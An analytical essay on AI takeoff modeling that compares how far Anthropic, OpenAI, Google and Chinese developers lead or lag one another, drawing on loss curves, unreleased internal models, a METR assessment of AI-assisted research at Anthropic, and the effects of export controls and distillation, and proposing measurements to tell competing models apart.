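The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry as a whole didn't accelerate in 2024, but that OpenAI roughly doubled its pace and took the lead. Anthropic sped up by a similar amount in late 2025 and has since overtaken OpenAI. The gap opened when OpenAI sped up alone and closed when Anthropic followed. This fits the toy model, in which the timing of each developer's speed-up matters more than the speed itself.

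Some observers attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist suspects that it came largely from large-scale training of reasoning models, which OpenAI had adopted a year earlier. If that is right, takeoff modelers can use the past two years to estimate how quickly competitors copy a new method, but not how much a leading company's AI helps it extend its lead.

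By August 2026 the best Chinese model also scored slightly higher than Google's best, though Google's score came from one of its smaller Flash models. On this index, the American lead over China was held by two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Scenarios with a single American leader can't easily represent a Chinese company that is behind those two but level with the rest of the American industry.

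### What else could explain the pattern?

These comparisons all use public models, but the leading labs have better unreleased ones. Anthropic's loss curve includes three, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that the November model was a marked improvement on Fable 5.2. Followers have unreleased models too, so public comparisons understate the gap only if leaders hold their models back for longer. If a leader's delay grew from one month to three while a follower's stayed the same, the true lead would grow by two months without any change in the public figures.

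METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That suggests Anthropic, at least, believes its methods would spread quickly if it described them.

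American export controls probably lengthen China's lag, while distillation and published methods probably shorten it. A steady lag could therefore mean that neither has much effect, or that both have large effects that cancel out. We can't tell which from the record, because chip rules, copying and the pace of research all changed during the same few years.

Having less compute may also hold followers back less than it seems. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP each. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This difference of up to 17-fold is large, but if the leader's recent gains came mostly from better methods at moderate scale, a follower that learned those methods could use many of them.

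Benchmarks also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using one fixed set of tests for the whole period is a mistake. Once the leader gets nearly every question right, a follower can close the gap in scores without matching the leader on anything harder. Combining many tests into one index reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the result still depends on which tests the index includes.

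Whether AI progress appears to have sped up depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared on three of four capability measures. Progress was steady throughout on the fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

The period since February 2026 is also very short. A follower that needed six months to copy an advance from that spring, and three more to train a model with it, would not have released the result until November. The capability data are therefore a reasonable test of the 2024 acceleration, but they contain almost no evidence about how followers responded to the steeper fall in loss.

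### What data would distinguish the models?

Measuring loss for leaders and followers on the same text would help most, because the possible results differ widely. A three-month lag meant a gap in loss of only 0.006 at OpenAI's earlier pace, but means a gap of 0.039 at the 2026 pace. If followers copy at a fixed human speed, their gap in loss should widen about sevenfold. If their progress speeds up in step with the leader's, the gap in loss should stay the same and the lag in months should shrink to about a seventh.

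Researchers can already do the open-weight half of this comparison, since anyone can test those models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured their loss on several kinds of text and found that among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 52 percent as fast as they did across the open frontier as a whole. Roughly half of the open models' progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining. A follower could keep up on capability tests for a while through later stages of training, even as it fell behind in pretraining. The comparison also requires the closed models' loss on the same text, which only their developers can supply.

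If leading developers published the dates when their internal models first reached each score, those dates would show whether their lead is longer in the models they use internally than in the models they release. Developers could publish the dates a year late and reveal little.

Separating the effects of diffusion from those of a follower's own research requires a change that affects only one of them. If a leader cut off access to its models and followers slowed down within a few months, distillation must have mattered. If followers kept their pace, their own relative speed must be higher than in models such as Gan's. A sudden change in China's chip supply would similarly test how much compute matters.

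To test the feedback loop, researchers would need to know how much AI speeds up research at both the leader and the follower. If they repeated an assessment like METR's at Anthropic at a Chinese company, using the same method, they could see whether the leader's research advantage grows as its technology lead widens. That advantage does grow in Sytsma's model, while in Gan's model the gap stabilizes. Researchers can't use ECI scores to tell which model is right, because a follower seven points behind may get almost as much research help from its AI as the leader does, or far less.
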